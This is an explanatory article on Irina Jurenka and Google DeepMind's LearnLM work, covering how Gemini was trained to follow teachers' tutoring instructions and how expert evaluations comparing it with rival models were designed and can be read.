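# Irina Jurenka and LearnLM after 2024: teaching Gemini to follow a teacher's instructions

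## Jurenka's role and her view of what an AI tutor should do

LearnLM is Google's name for its work on the teaching ability of Gemini, the company's main family of AI models, and for the experimental models that came from that work. Irina Jurenka leads the research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The work starts from the observation that a chatbot usually answers a student's homework question completely and at once, while a good human tutor often holds the answer back, asks what the student has tried, and offers a hint.

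Chatbots behave this way because of how companies train them. A language model learns to produce text by predicting which words come next in huge amounts of existing text. Developers then train it to be "helpful", and Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) that this kind of helpfulness is often at odds with learning. Students can get answers to their homework but miss the practice. They can also mistake easy access to expert-sounding text for their own knowledge, which Jurenka and her colleagues call an illusion of mastery.

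The easier remedy is a system instruction, a text that a developer or teacher gives the model before the conversation starts, such as an order never to reveal a final answer. It takes precedence over what the student types later. Fine-tuning alters the model itself. Yossi Matias, the head of Google Research, described it in an interview for Sarlin and Kornell's *New Year, New Ideas with Google Part 4* as adding training data to an existing model so that it handles particular tasks better. Among other things, he wanted a tutor to give a partial answer and then encourage the student to work out the next part. *Some thoughts on Google's recent AI for education work* (2024), by the British education-technology agency Jisc, notes that no existing data set defined a good tutor, so Google built its own, partly by paying people to hold tutoring conversations over a text interface.

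Google's teams judge the result against five principles from learning science. Julia Wilkowski, who leads Google's learning science team, listed them for the podcast EdTech Insiders at a Google DeepMind forum in London:

- inspire active learning, so that the learner solves, recalls and explains instead of only reading;
- manage cognitive load, meaning the amount of new material a learner has to hold in mind at once;
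- adapt to the learner's goals and needs;
- stimulate curiosity;
- deepen metacognition, which is a learner's awareness of their own thinking, including what they have not yet understood.

These aims don't specify what a tutor should do next in a given conversation. Tal Oppenheimer, a director of product management for learning at Google, told EdTech Insiders that someone meeting a subject for the first time may need an overview before any active learning. She added that active learning requires different tools for mathematics than for a novel.

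Accounts of where the principles came from differ a little. Wilkowski said they were distilled from published research. The training-software company Disco, in *How Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI build AI-fluent teams* (2026), traced them to interviews and workshops with educators and students "globally". That overstates their reach, since the two workshops that Jurenka and colleagues describe both took place in the UK, with 60 learners, mainly university students, and 34 educators, mainly high school teachers of science and mathematics. The researchers expect views on AI in education to differ substantially between cultures.

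### Career

Jurenka worked in neuroscience and machine learning before moving into education. According to the ASU+GSV Summit's conference biography, *Irina Jurenka*, she studied experimental psychology at Westminster University and won a British Psychological Society award for undergraduates. She then took a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Oxford, where she studied how the auditory brain processes speech. During those years she also worked on a poker-playing AI, on machine learning for finance, and on speech recognition at Google Research.

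At DeepMind she first worked on representations, the internal forms in which a brain or a model encodes information, drawing on physics and neuroscience. She then worked on reasoning in language models and later on education. Most biographies give her title as research lead, but an undated OECD conference page, *Irina Jurenka*, gives it as research director.

Jurenka described her own role in a later podcast interview with Diane Tavenner and Michael Horn, *DeepMind’s Learnings in Developing an AI Tutor*. She had joined DeepMind ten years earlier, when it was a very small and academic group, and her job was to do basic research and publish papers. She had worked on education for only about three years. When Tavenner asked whether she was both a learning scientist and a technologist, Jurenka answered that she was at most "a beginner learning scientist". She pointed instead to the team's learning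 scientists, a teacher it had just hired, another teacher who consults for it, and academic advisers.

The answer is modest, but it describes the division of labour fairly. Jurenka's expertise is in how models learn. She told Horn and Tavenner that her group's task is to find the basic scientific problems at the intersection of language models and education, and to work out tractable solutions. Knowledge of teaching has to come from others, which helps explain why so much of the project consists of asking teachers what they think.

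### The 2024 report

The project's first technical report came out in May 2024, with Jurenka as first author. Jurenka and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 into a separate text-based tutor called LearnLM-Tutor and compared it with an ordinary Gemini 1.0 given a tutoring prompt. They built seven benchmarks, which included both human and automatic evaluations and produced either scores or written feedback. Educators preferred LearnLM-Tutor on most of the teaching qualities they rated. Jurenka and colleagues acknowledged that teachers find it hard to put their intuitions into a prompt, and that researchers lack a shared framework for judging good teaching, even within learning science. This hampers training as much as testing, because developers need a measure of success before they can improve a model against it.

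### Public statements

Jurenka explained her views to a general audience in Google DeepMind's *AI in the Classroom with Irina Jurenka*, a podcast episode of 23 October 2024 with the mathematician Hannah Fry. One Cerebral's newsletter *AI in EdTech* summarises the conversation mostly in its own words, so it is a better guide to the substance of her views than to her wording.

Her central claim there is that no single way of teaching suits everyone. A method that works for one student may fail with another, and a history lesson on a sensitive topic needs different handling from an algebra lesson. She concluded that an AI tutor should be steerable, so that teachers can fit it to their own style and to the cultural setting of the subject. Her team had already run into this problem. In ShiffBot, an earlier Google experiment, developers worked with Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New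 York University and on YouTube, to give a chatbot his encouraging manner. His students found it useful. Jurenka and colleagues kept ShiffBot's rule against giving away answers in LearnLM-Tutor, but they did not try to copy Shiffman's personality or teaching style. A manner that suits one teacher's students is a poor default for other students. Two months after the Fry interview, the LearnLM team made following a teacher's instructions the aim of its training.

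Jurenka also holds that AI should support teachers, not replace them. In the Fry interview she favoured fitting AI tools into existing schooling over rebuilding schooling around them, and One Cerebral quotes her as saying, "New technology doesn't break educational systems. Educational systems kind of tame new technology." Horn reports that she ended the later interview by expressing hope for a thoughtful blend of technology and irreplaceable human teachers.

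The remark about taming is the more open to dispute of the two. It fits technologies that reach students through schools, such as computer labs or learning platforms, but a general chatbot reaches students directly. Shantanu Sinha, the vice president in charge of Google for Education, told EdTech Insiders that students are already using AI on their own, sometimes in ways their teachers would not approve of, and that Google wants to put educators "back in control". His comments suggest that schools have not yet tamed this technology.

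Her third theme with Fry was dependence on AI. Students who rely on it for answers may believe they have mastered material they never worked through. Jurenka and colleagues report that teachers at the UK workshops shared this fear and warned of a future in which learners lose their autonomy. The team's early interviews with learners were more hopeful. Participants asked for help in small steps and did not want the tutor to give too much away, because they took pride in doing things themselves. But these were three adults who had chosen to learn Python out of interest. A fifteen-year-old with an assignment due in the morning has other reasons for opening a chatbot, and can switch to another if the tutor withholds the answer.

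Jurenka and her colleagues chose to change the model as well as the prompt. She appeared with Markus Kunesch, the research programme's technical lead, and Muktha Ananda, who leads engineering for learning at Google, on BOLD's *Ed-Technical Season 2 Episode 9*. The episode's hosts write that standard language models are designed as assistants, not teachers, and that Google's teams used fine-tuning to produce teaching behaviours that prompts alone could not.

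### How human should an AI tutor be?

Students at the 2024 workshops said they felt more comfortable asking an AI tutor for clarification than a human one, because it seemed less formal and they were less afraid of being judged. Jurenka acknowledged this advantage in the Fry interview. According to One Cerebral's summary, she also warned that a student may come to feel a connection that is not there, so an AI tutor should remain recognisably a tool and not mislead students about what it can do.

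*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (May 2025) discusses the question at more length. The LearnLM team had "long debated" whether likeness to a human was the right goal, and concluded that it was not. They argue that AI will do more good as a tool that complements and empowers human teachers than as an agent that tries to approximate them.

Their argument starts with the bonds teachers build with students, which affect motivation and achievement. Teachers can also show what learning looks like by being curious in front of a class or admitting that they do not know something. The strengths of an AI system are that it is always available, has almost unlimited patience and does not make students feel judged. But some traditional techniques depend on a degree of social pressure. The team's example is Socratic questioning, in which the teacher asks question after question and leaves most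 of the reasoning to the student. Students put up with this partly because they trust and respect the person asking. They tend to see using an AI system as a transaction, so they have less reason to stay with a hard question and more reason to demand the answer. The team therefore suggests that AI tutors may need their own teaching techniques, and that copying human ones may not serve learners well.

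The team's own methods fit poorly with this position. The same study's questionnaire asked how similar each model seemed to "a very good human tutor". Participants also volunteered the comparison. One music teacher said it felt like working with a human tutor, and an English teacher called Gemini "scarily human". *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* concedes that the question may have encouraged such remarks.

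A reasonable defence is that teachers know human tutors and have few other standards to judge by, and that the team ranked the models on a different question, about which tutor had shown better tutoring. This does not fully remove the difficulty, because teachers prize warmth and encouragement, which also make software seem human. Training a model towards teachers' preferences is therefore likely to make it seem more human, whatever the developer believes about the proper role of AI. The model could then lose some of the impersonality that made students comfortable.

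An early trial gives mixed support to the team's argument about Socratic questioning. The British mathematics platform Eedi ran the trial with Google, using LearnLM to draft messages to pupils. According to the Mr Barton Maths podcast's *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*, these pupils did better on short-term transfer questions than those with human tutors, probably because the AI was "relentlessly Socratic" while busy human tutors cut the questioning short. So pupils will, at least sometimes, tolerate a machine's questions. But a human tutor supervised the AI and could approve or edit each message before it was sent, according to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*. Kaiz Alarakyia, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, told Disco that the supervisors stepped in mostly over motivation and the relationship with the pupil, and hardly ever over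 factual errors. This supports the idea of AI as a complement, but not Disco's larger claim that people and AI together beat either alone, because the trial compared supervised AI only with human tutors and fixed written hints, and no group of pupils worked with AI alone.

According to Stanford SCALE, AI tutoring is appealing because it promises to reach more students at lower cost, but this should be weighed against the value of a personal connection. The human tutor is the expensive part of the arrangement the LearnLM team recommends, so a school with a tight budget will be tempted to drop the tutor first.

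Google's corporate statements take the same position but give less argument for it. Gomes, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write in *AI and the Future of Learning* that human relationships will always be central to teaching, and Google's *AI and learning* says the aim is not to replace the human elements of education. Google supplies software to schools, so it has a commercial reason to reassure teachers. The LearnLM team's version deserves more weight because the team gives reasons that a trial could disprove.

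### Limits of attribution

Despite her public profile, Jurenka is one of many people behind LearnLM. Even the 2024 report has more than seventy authors, and it marks Kunesch as an equal contributor. The December 2024 report, *LearnLM* (2024), lists her alphabetically among its core contributors. According to its acknowledgements, it covers only a small part of a project spread across Google DeepMind, Google Research, YouTube and several other parts of the company. The May 2025 study is credited at the top to "LearnLM Team, Google" rather than to named individuals, so its case against human-like tutors is the team's, although it agrees with what she told Fry.

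Other people speak for the products. Ben Gomes, Google's chief technologist for learning and sustainability, signed Google's post introducing LearnLM, and he and four other executives signed the November 2025 position paper. Job titles do not clearly distinguish Jurenka's role either, because Disco introduces Alarakyia as head of AI for Education research at Google DeepMind, a description close to Jurenka's own.

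## Training Gemini to follow teaching instructions

After the May 2024 report, schools, education-technology companies, non-profit organisations and government agencies contacted Google, wanting to try its models or work with the team. The LearnLM team reviewed these submissions, held more than 20 follow-up interviews and asked Google's product teams what they needed. In response, the team changed its goal in the December 2024 report, *LearnLM*, from training one idea of good tutoring into the model to making the model teach in whatever way its system instruction described.

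One reason was that people wanted different tutors. The team concluded that ideal tutoring is "prohibitively difficult to define", because a tutor has to suit many ages, subjects, languages, cultures, products and philosophies, and the right behaviour in one setting may be wrong in another. For example, two of Google's sample instructions are both defensible, but no single default could satisfy both. Under one, for an introductory Python course, the tutor must guide students and never give them a solution. Under the other, on Google's developer page *LearnLM*, a homework tutor must ask whether the student wants the answer, guidance or feedback, and explain the full solution if the student picks the answer.

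Developers most often asked for a model that could follow a system instruction and run a tutor-led exercise. They wanted to be confident that rules such as "do not give away the answer" or "stay on topic" would hold even when a student tried to get round them.

Fine-tuning a separate model for each product could meet these needs for a while, but the team judged it impractical because of the cost, the maintenance and how quickly the underlying models improve. For example, the team built its first tutor on Gemini 1.0, and by December 2024 it was working with Gemini 1.5 Pro while Google was already releasing Gemini 2.0. The team therefore expected prompting to remain the best way for developers to specify how a tutor behaves, "despite its shortcomings".

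This was a partial reversal, since Jurenka and colleagues had argued that good AI tutors were slow to arrive largely because such prompts are hard to write. The new approach makes the model better at following a good prompt, but doesn't make the prompt easier to write.

### Hard and soft constraints

Instruction following is a model's ability to carry out the instructions in its prompts. Pedagogical instruction following applies this idea to teaching. Each training or test conversation comes with a system instruction that describes how the model should teach, and the model succeeds if its replies fit that description. Some instructions are a single sentence, such as "You are a knowledgeable writing coach". Others run to several paragraphs and include conditional rules, such as changing the topic after a certain number of correct answers.

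*LearnLM* distinguishes between hard and soft constraints, both of which tutors need. A hard constraint is a requirement that a reply either meets or breaks, such as "do not reveal the answer" or a limit of 100 words. A soft constraint is a guideline about style, persona or tone that a reply can follow to varying degrees, such as "use a motivating tone".

A computer program can check some hard constraints, such as word limits, and IFEval, a widely used public test of instruction following, consists of constraints of this kind. Teaching instructions are mostly harder to check. Suppose the answer to a problem is 5 and the tutor must not reveal it. A program could search each reply for the number, but it would miss a hint that the answer is one more than four. It would also wrongly flag a tutor who confirms a 5 that the student has already worked out. Judging such cases requires understanding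 the conversation, so the training relies heavily on human raters.

### One instruction through every stage

Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. For LearnLM, its stages are supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. An invented example shows what each stage contributes. A school writes a system instruction for an algebra tutor. The tutor must never reveal an answer, should be encouraging, and should move to the next topic after the student gives three correct replies. The student is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20.

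In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on complete example conversations and learns to reproduce the tutor's side. Here the example conversation opens with the school's instruction. The student asks for the answer, and the tutor asks what could be subtracted from both sides. The student reaches 3x = 15 and then x = 5, and solves two more equations before the tutor moves on to inequalities.

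The team had already used supervised fine-tuning for the May 2024 tutor, on both human-written and synthetic data. Each training conversation now begins with a different instruction that specifically describes the teaching to follow.

The team found that vague instructions do harm here, and the algebra example shows why. Imagine that the same conversation opened only with "You are a helpful tutor". Nothing in those words predicts that the tutor will hold back x = 5 or change topic after the third correct reply. SFT adjusts the model to raise the probability of the tutor's actual words, which can be written as

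p(reply | instruction, conversation so far).

If the instruction does not help the model predict the reply, the model gains nothing by using it. After many such examples, it learns to ignore instructions, including the precise ones that a teacher may write later. Specific instructions teach the model to use them, especially if another conversation in the data starts with an instruction to give full worked solutions and shows a tutor doing so. The same question from a student then leads to two different replies, and only the instruction explains the difference.

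Next the team collects human judgements. It starts each new conversation with a different teaching instruction, and raters label the model's replies by how closely they follow it. Suppose the algebra student writes that the teacher has given permission to see the answer. One reply gives the answer, x = 5. Another only refuses. A third explains that the answer will have to wait and asks what is left after removing 5 from both sides. A rater would probably rank the third reply first because it withholds the answer and is also encouraging, while the second meets only the hard constraint.

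Longer conversations produce less obvious cases. The student might solve two equations, get one wrong and then solve another. The school asked for three correct replies but didn't specify whether they had to be consecutive. Raters have to decide what the instruction most plausibly means, and the model is trained on labels that reflect their interpretation.

These labels train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well the raters would think a reply follows the instruction, given the conversation so far. It can score far more replies than people could read. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the tutor model writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the algebra tutor gives in to the student's claim about permission, the reply gets a low score and the model becomes less likely to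 give in again.

According to *LearnLM*, SFT seemed to make Gemini "somewhat" better at following teaching instructions, while reinforcement learning was "significantly more effective". The team attributes the difference to the subtle distinctions that human preferences often contain about how to interpret and follow an instruction over a long conversation. This is plausible because an example conversation shows one acceptable way to apply the three-replies rule, whereas a set of rated replies also shows where a tutor goes wrong.

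But the report's modelling section gives no figures for this comparison. It also leaves out the sizes of the data sets, the proportions in which the team mixed them with Gemini's data, and who the raters were. Other researchers can follow the method in outline but cannot repeat it or estimate how much human labelling the improvement required.

The raters' task also limits what the training can achieve. Raters judged whether a reply followed the instruction, so a reward model trained on their labels doesn't measure whether the student could later solve an equation alone. If a school writes a poor instruction, the reply that follows it most faithfully scores highest.

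### Co-training with Gemini

For the May 2024 tutor, the team ran its own fine-tuning after Google had finished Gemini's standard post-training. This order risks what researchers call forgetting, in which later training on narrow material damages what a model learned earlier. A model trained last on only tutoring conversations may become worse at reasoning, interpreting images or following safety rules.

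From December 2024 the team instead mixed its data directly into Gemini's own supervised fine-tuning, reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages, an approach it calls co-training. The model trains on tutoring conversations and ordinary requests together, so training still covers its other skills while it learns to teach.

Without system instructions, the training mixture would contain contradictory examples. Ordinary chat data train the model to give the solution when asked to solve 3x + 5 = 20, while tutoring data train it to hold the solution back. The model could then withhold answers from an engineer who needs a number, or give them away to a pupil. System instructions mark the conversations in which the model should hold back. Pedagogical instruction following therefore let Google add teaching data to a general-purpose model without changing how it responds to everyone else.

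Co-training also lets the team keep LearnLM up to date as Google changes how it trains Gemini. LearnLM's training and safety evaluation now follow the same procedure as Gemini 1.5's. The team says co-training protects against forgetting, but the modelling section gives no before-and-after scores to show how well it does so.

Teaching data now share a training process with Google's other priorities, which may have a drawback that the team does not discuss. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, especially with "verifiable rewards", which suit tasks whose results a program can check, and with rewards that a model generates. Teaching instructions are poorly suited to automatic checks, although model-generated rewards might work better for them. Google has not explained how much weight teaching still has in this newer mixture.

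### From a separate model to Gemini 2.5 and later

LearnLM first reached developers in late 2024 as an experimental model in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. The team built it on Gemini 1.5 Pro. LearnLM was already being merged into Gemini by then. According to the December report, Gemini 2.0 included "a subset" of the LearnLM improvements, though the report doesn't specify which. The separate model continued for a time. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash & LearnLM 2.0*, discusses a LearnLM 2.0 that appeared at about the same time as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the faster and cheaper version of Gemini 2.5.

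The main step came with Gemini 2.5. Google announced at I/O 2025, its developer conference, that it was "infusing LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5", according to the company's *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini*. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* reports that the LearnLM team had integrated the experimental model's teaching abilities into the main Gemini family, where they enhanced 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

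The team added that the forthcoming technical report on Gemini 2.5 would give details. The report's post-training section describes SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning in general terms and does not mention LearnLM. The list of capabilities that received specific work includes code, factuality, long documents, languages, audio, video and agents, but not teaching. These parts of the report therefore give no technical explanation of "infused".

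Google AI Studio no longer lists LearnLM separately, and LearnLM's capabilities are part of Gemini from the 2.5 series onwards, according to Google's notice to developers, last updated on 29 April 2026. A developer who wants LearnLM's behaviour should therefore use Gemini 2.5 Pro or a later model and supply a teaching instruction. Google Cloud also describes the improvements as available directly in Gemini, and it presents only version 2.5 as infused with LearnLM.

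There is less evidence for later models. The phrase "from the 2.5 series onwards" implicitly covers Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, but the notice names neither. Google's *100+ ways to use Gemini in K-12 Education*, a guide for schools that cites figures from February 2026, describes Gemini as "infused with LearnLM" without giving a version number. Google appears to have said nothing specific about LearnLM in Gemini 4.

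Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is the best technical source for Gemini 3. It lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement-learning data and human preferences among the post-training material, again without mentioning LearnLM, and states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Teaching behaviour therefore could not carry over through Gemini 2.5's weights, and Google would have had to train the new model on the LearnLM data or something similar. Co-training makes this easy, but the model card does not confirm that Google did it.

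*TEAS* (2026), an outside paper that proposes a standard for trustworthy educational AI, is more definite than Google about LearnLM's role in Gemini 3 Pro. It describes the model as integrating LearnLM and credits specialised training for the model's score of 2.5 out of 3 on Socratic teaching. The test used only five questions. It also did not compare Gemini 3 Pro with a version trained without the teaching data, so it cannot show whether that training produced the score.

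Gemini 3 Pro's model card lists "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as one of the model's two main risks. This matters more to teachers than to most users because a tutoring session is one long conversation, and a rule against revealing answers still has to hold in the twentieth reply.

### What the design leaves to teachers

The design applies Jurenka's view that teachers should be able to steer an AI tutor. Schools that favour questioning and schools that favour direct explanation can use the same model with different instructions.

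The model is not completely neutral between teaching methods. Google explains in *Evidence-Based Exemplar* (2025) that it developed LearnLM both to follow teaching instructions and to adhere to principles of learning science. The team focused its data collection on instructions it had often seen developers of AI tutors use. The model may therefore follow a teacher's unusual method less reliably.

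Teachers and developers also have to write the instructions. Those for the Python course, which come from the LearnLM team's test scenarios, run to several paragraphs and include three requests for brief answers and two threats to fire the tutor. The repetition and threats suggest that earlier, politer drafts had failed. The December report sets the goal of making such instructions "as simple and intuitive as possible", which implies that they were not yet simple.

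Even a clear instruction can contain a loophole. Google's sample instructions for test preparation tell the tutor to give the correct answer and continue whenever a student asks to move on to another question. A student could ask to move on every time and collect all the answers. Better instruction following would not prevent this, because the model would be doing what it was instructed to do. Teachers know how students behave, but many lack the practice in writing for language models that is also needed to notice the loophole. The reviewer in Tech & Learning's *Google's New AI Tutor LearnLM Is Trained On Learning Science* praised LearnLM as a tutor "that you can instruct to behave in certain ways", but that is only one education technology writer's impression.

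Instructions can also conflict with what a learner wants. The team's guidelines for writing test scenarios give the system instruction strict precedence only in classrooms, where the tutor should follow the teacher or school whatever the student asks. For people studying on their own, the tutor should still try to follow the instruction of the company that runs it, but may defer to the learner when the two conflict. This is sensible for an adult learning algebra for pleasure, but works less well for a pupil doing school homework in a self-study app, because the tutor has no instructions from the school.

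The largest gap concerns students who use Gemini without a system instruction. Because the training ties teaching behaviour to that instruction, little in an ordinary chat prompts the model to withhold an answer, and the ordinary chat data in the training mixture favour giving one. Some teaching behaviour may still carry over. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, the May 2025 comparison of Gemini with its rivals, does not show whether it does, because every scenario included a system instruction.

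A product can fill the gap by providing the teaching approach itself, as Google does with Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads users through a problem step by step. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced the feature for Search and Google Classroom. When a student uses such a feature without a teacher's involvement, Google has to choose the pedagogy, which the December 2024 design left to others.

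## How teaching experts rated LearnLM and Gemini

The LearnLM team used people to test its models as well as to train them. For the December 2024 report, the team asked experienced tutors to act as learners in conversations with AI models and asked other experts to judge the transcripts.

### The December 2024 test

The team first wrote 49 learning scenarios, drawing on what education companies, schools and Google's product teams wanted from an AI tutor. Each scenario describes a subject, a learner, a goal, any material to work from, and the model's system instruction. In one, a high school student who found *Hamlet* dry has to discuss Yorick's skull in class the next day. The role-player opens by asking the tutor to explain the skull's significance and adds, "Be quick." The role-player then argues with the tutor and tries to change the subject. The system instruction tells the tutor to plan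 the lesson, adapt to the student's replies and finish once the student has shown understanding.

The role-players had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. After training and a quiz, each chose a scenario and played it twice, once with LearnLM and once with a competing model. The order was random, and the interface didn't show either model's name. Both models received the same instruction, material and opening message. Each conversation had to last at least ten turns, counting both sides, and most lasted about twenty.

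A separate group of experts with similar qualifications then read the transcripts. They rated each tutor on 29 statements, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly." Twenty-five of the statements fall under Google's five learning-science principles, and the other four cover general matters such as accuracy. The experts then compared the two tutors on five questions, including which one tutored better and which followed its system instruction better. They answered on a seven-point scale from "first tutor was much better" to "second tutor was much better".

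The test produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments. About three experts reviewed each pair of conversations, and each expert filled in three questionnaires per pair, so the assessment total probably counts every questionnaire separately.

*LearnLM* gives two sizes for each group of participants. The main study had 168 role-players, and the higher figure of 186 includes 18 medical students from a small additional study. The main study had 228 judges, and nine physician educators from the medical study bring the total to 237, but the report also gives a figure of 248 and does not account for the other 11.

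### What the preference percentages mean

The judges preferred LearnLM to all three of the other models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team had built LearnLM from. The report gives the results as average "preference strengths", which are not win rates.

According to the methods appendix, the team estimated the mean score on the comparison scale, adjusting for differences between raters and between scenarios. The scale runs from −3 (the rival was much better) through 0 (about the same) to +3 (LearnLM was much better). If 100% means that every judge gave LearnLM the top score, then

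preference strength = mean score ÷ 3.

Suppose ten experts compare LearnLM with a rival. Two call LearnLM better (+2 each), three call it slightly better (+1 each), two see no difference, and three call the rival slightly better (−1 each). The scores total 4, so the mean is 0.4 and the preference strength is 13%. LearnLM wins five of the eight comparisons that were not ties, or 63%. If four experts had instead called LearnLM slightly better and six had seen no difference, the preference strength would still be 13%, but LearnLM would have won every comparison that was not a tie.

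The same conversion gives these approximate scores for the published results:

| Rival | Preference strength | Mean score (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +31% | +0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +13% | +0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11% | +0.3 |

On average, the judges found LearnLM slightly better than GPT-4o. Its leads over Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less than half as large. The report's abstract calls all three preferences substantial, which is generous for the two smaller leads.

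The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most useful for judging the effect of LearnLM's training, because the two models share a base model and the main known difference between them is the teaching data that the team mixed into post-training. GPT-4o and Claude differ from LearnLM in almost every respect, so a lead over them could come from general ability or writing style. The Gemini comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of the teaching data, because the LearnLM version was eight weeks newer. LearnLM also wrote about a third more per turn, 174 words against 130, although the team found no clear relationship between length and perceived quality.

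All four models received positive average ratings in every category of the 29 statements. LearnLM scored highest in each category and stood out most on active learning, metacognition and curiosity.

### The role-players were less impressed

The experts who had acted as learners also compared pairs of tutors, and they preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts who read the transcripts could therefore see a difference from the added teaching data, but similar experts who took part in the conversations hardly noticed it.

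A random sample of 203 of the role-players' explanations suggests why. Those who preferred LearnLM were more likely to mention that it challenged them, kept to the topic or made them work for the answer. Those who preferred the other tutor wrote somewhat more often about clarity, the amount of information and conversational style. One found LearnLM "a bit patronizing", and another thought it too reluctant to give answers when the student clearly needed them.

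The medical study had a similar split. Its students, only 18 medical students in all, had no decisive preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although they tended to find LearnLM more enjoyable. The nine physician educators who read the transcripts favoured LearnLM on all five questions, with a preference strength of 6.1% on which model tutored better.

Google's public summary, *LearnLM outperformed other AI models in a recent technical study*, omits this disagreement and reports that "pedagogy experts and testers" preferred LearnLM's results over those of other models. If "testers" means the role-players, the claim is clearly true only for the comparison with GPT-4o.

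### The May 2025 arena

In May 2025 the team tested the merged model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in what it called an "arena for learning". The method was almost the same as before, again with 49 scenarios. A group of 189 educators and other experts played learners in 1,333 match-ups, and 206 judged the transcripts. The team cut the rubric to the 25 statements on teaching principles, which removed the statement on factual accuracy.

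The evaluation compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and two versions of GPT-4o. One was from August 2024, and the other was ChatGPT-4o, the version the ChatGPT app used at the time.

The judges preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of match-ups, excluding ties. This is a win rate, so it is not comparable with the 13% from December. When asked which tutor had shown better tutoring, the judges chose Gemini 81.8% of the time against the older GPT-4o, 74.2% against o3, 71.3% against Claude and 61.0% against ChatGPT-4o. Gemini also scored highest on all five principles.

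The arena could not show how much LearnLM had contributed to these wins, because it included no version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the teaching data. The team had made that kind of comparison in December, when it tested LearnLM against the model it came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have won partly because it was a stronger model in general. Gemini also seems to have taken part in every match-up, since 49 scenarios, four rivals and an average of 6.8 role-players for each pairing in each scenario give a total of about 1,333. If so, the rivals' ranking among themselves depended entirely on how each did against Gemini.

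The role-players again saw less difference between the models than the judges did. When asked which conversation had brought them closer to their learning goal, they ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally. The team thinks this is because students often like help that is bad for their learning. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor.

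This is plausible, but the test conditions may also have affected the result. Several role-players complained that Gemini, which the team was running on experimental servers, was slow, and one described waits of four to five minutes between messages. The judges read finished transcripts, so they did not experience the delays. ChatGPT-4o was at a disadvantage because the test interface did not properly display LaTeX, a code for mathematical notation, and some participants could not read its equations. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* does not estimate the effect of either problem.

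The team added three narrower tests:

- **Rewriting texts for a reading level.** The models adapted 20 articles for four American school grades. Gemini missed the intended level by 0.99 grades on average, against 1.74 for ChatGPT-4o in second place.
- **Grading.** The models applied official marking schemes to 2,000 answers by students in Ghana. Gemini and ChatGPT-4o both matched the experts' scores 84.1% of the time, only just ahead of o3 at 83.3%.
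- **Spotting mistakes in mathematics.** Gemini scored 87.4% on a public test from Khan Academy, an education non-profit, and Claude scored 85.8%. Gemini's lead came from accepting correct work more reliably. On wrong answers Claude did very slightly better, 80.7% against 80.1%.

The mathematics result deserves some caution because the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to decide whether each model had responded correctly. The original test used an OpenAI model. The differences are small enough for a slight bias in the grader to matter.

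### What expert ratings can show

Google designed and ran both tests, chose the scenarios and then used the results in its marketing, calling Gemini 2.5 "the world's leading model for learning" based on the arena results. But to reduce bias, the team hid the models' identities from participants, had separate experts judge the transcripts, and published its rubric, its questions and several complete scenarios.

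These precautions protect against bias in the raters, but not in the choice of scenarios. The scenarios reflect much the same common uses as LearnLM's training data, so LearnLM should do well on them, and the results may not hold for less common uses.

*TEAS*, the educational AI standard proposed by the head of an education start-up, objects more broadly that LearnLM's commitment to learning science is a design philosophy and gives institutions nothing they can test against their own curriculum. This is too harsh, since another group could reuse the published rubric with its own material. But that group would need to recruit many expert raters, and the LearnLM team names the expense as one of the method's main limitations.

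A more serious weakness is that adults played the students. The judges found that these role-players followed their assigned persona in 93.4% of the December transcripts, but that doesn't show whether the persona resembled a real fourteen-year-old. A tutor with a degree who pretends to be confused about algebra already knows the answer and loses nothing if the session goes badly.

For the same reason, neither test could measure learning. In the December report, the team wrote that it was "unclear how well the results translate to improvements in learning outcomes". The team planned to move towards studies of outcomes, and in the arena report it called for randomized controlled trials, which assign students to a tutor by chance and measure what they learn. The ratings are still useful for comparing models quickly during development. They are also good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more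 like the tutor that experts wanted than its rivals of May 2025 did.

### Independent tests of newer models

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced every model in these two comparisons, but Google Cloud has continued to present both results to customers. Outside researchers have mostly tested newer Gemini models on narrower tasks than a full tutoring session.

Some of these tests are too limited to prove much, including the five-question check of Gemini 3 Pro in *TEAS*. In *TeachLM* (2025), the developers of a competing model tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with Guided Learning and similar modes from OpenAI and Anthropic. After dozens of conversations, they called the teaching abilities of all three "rudimentary", but they described their assessment as informal.

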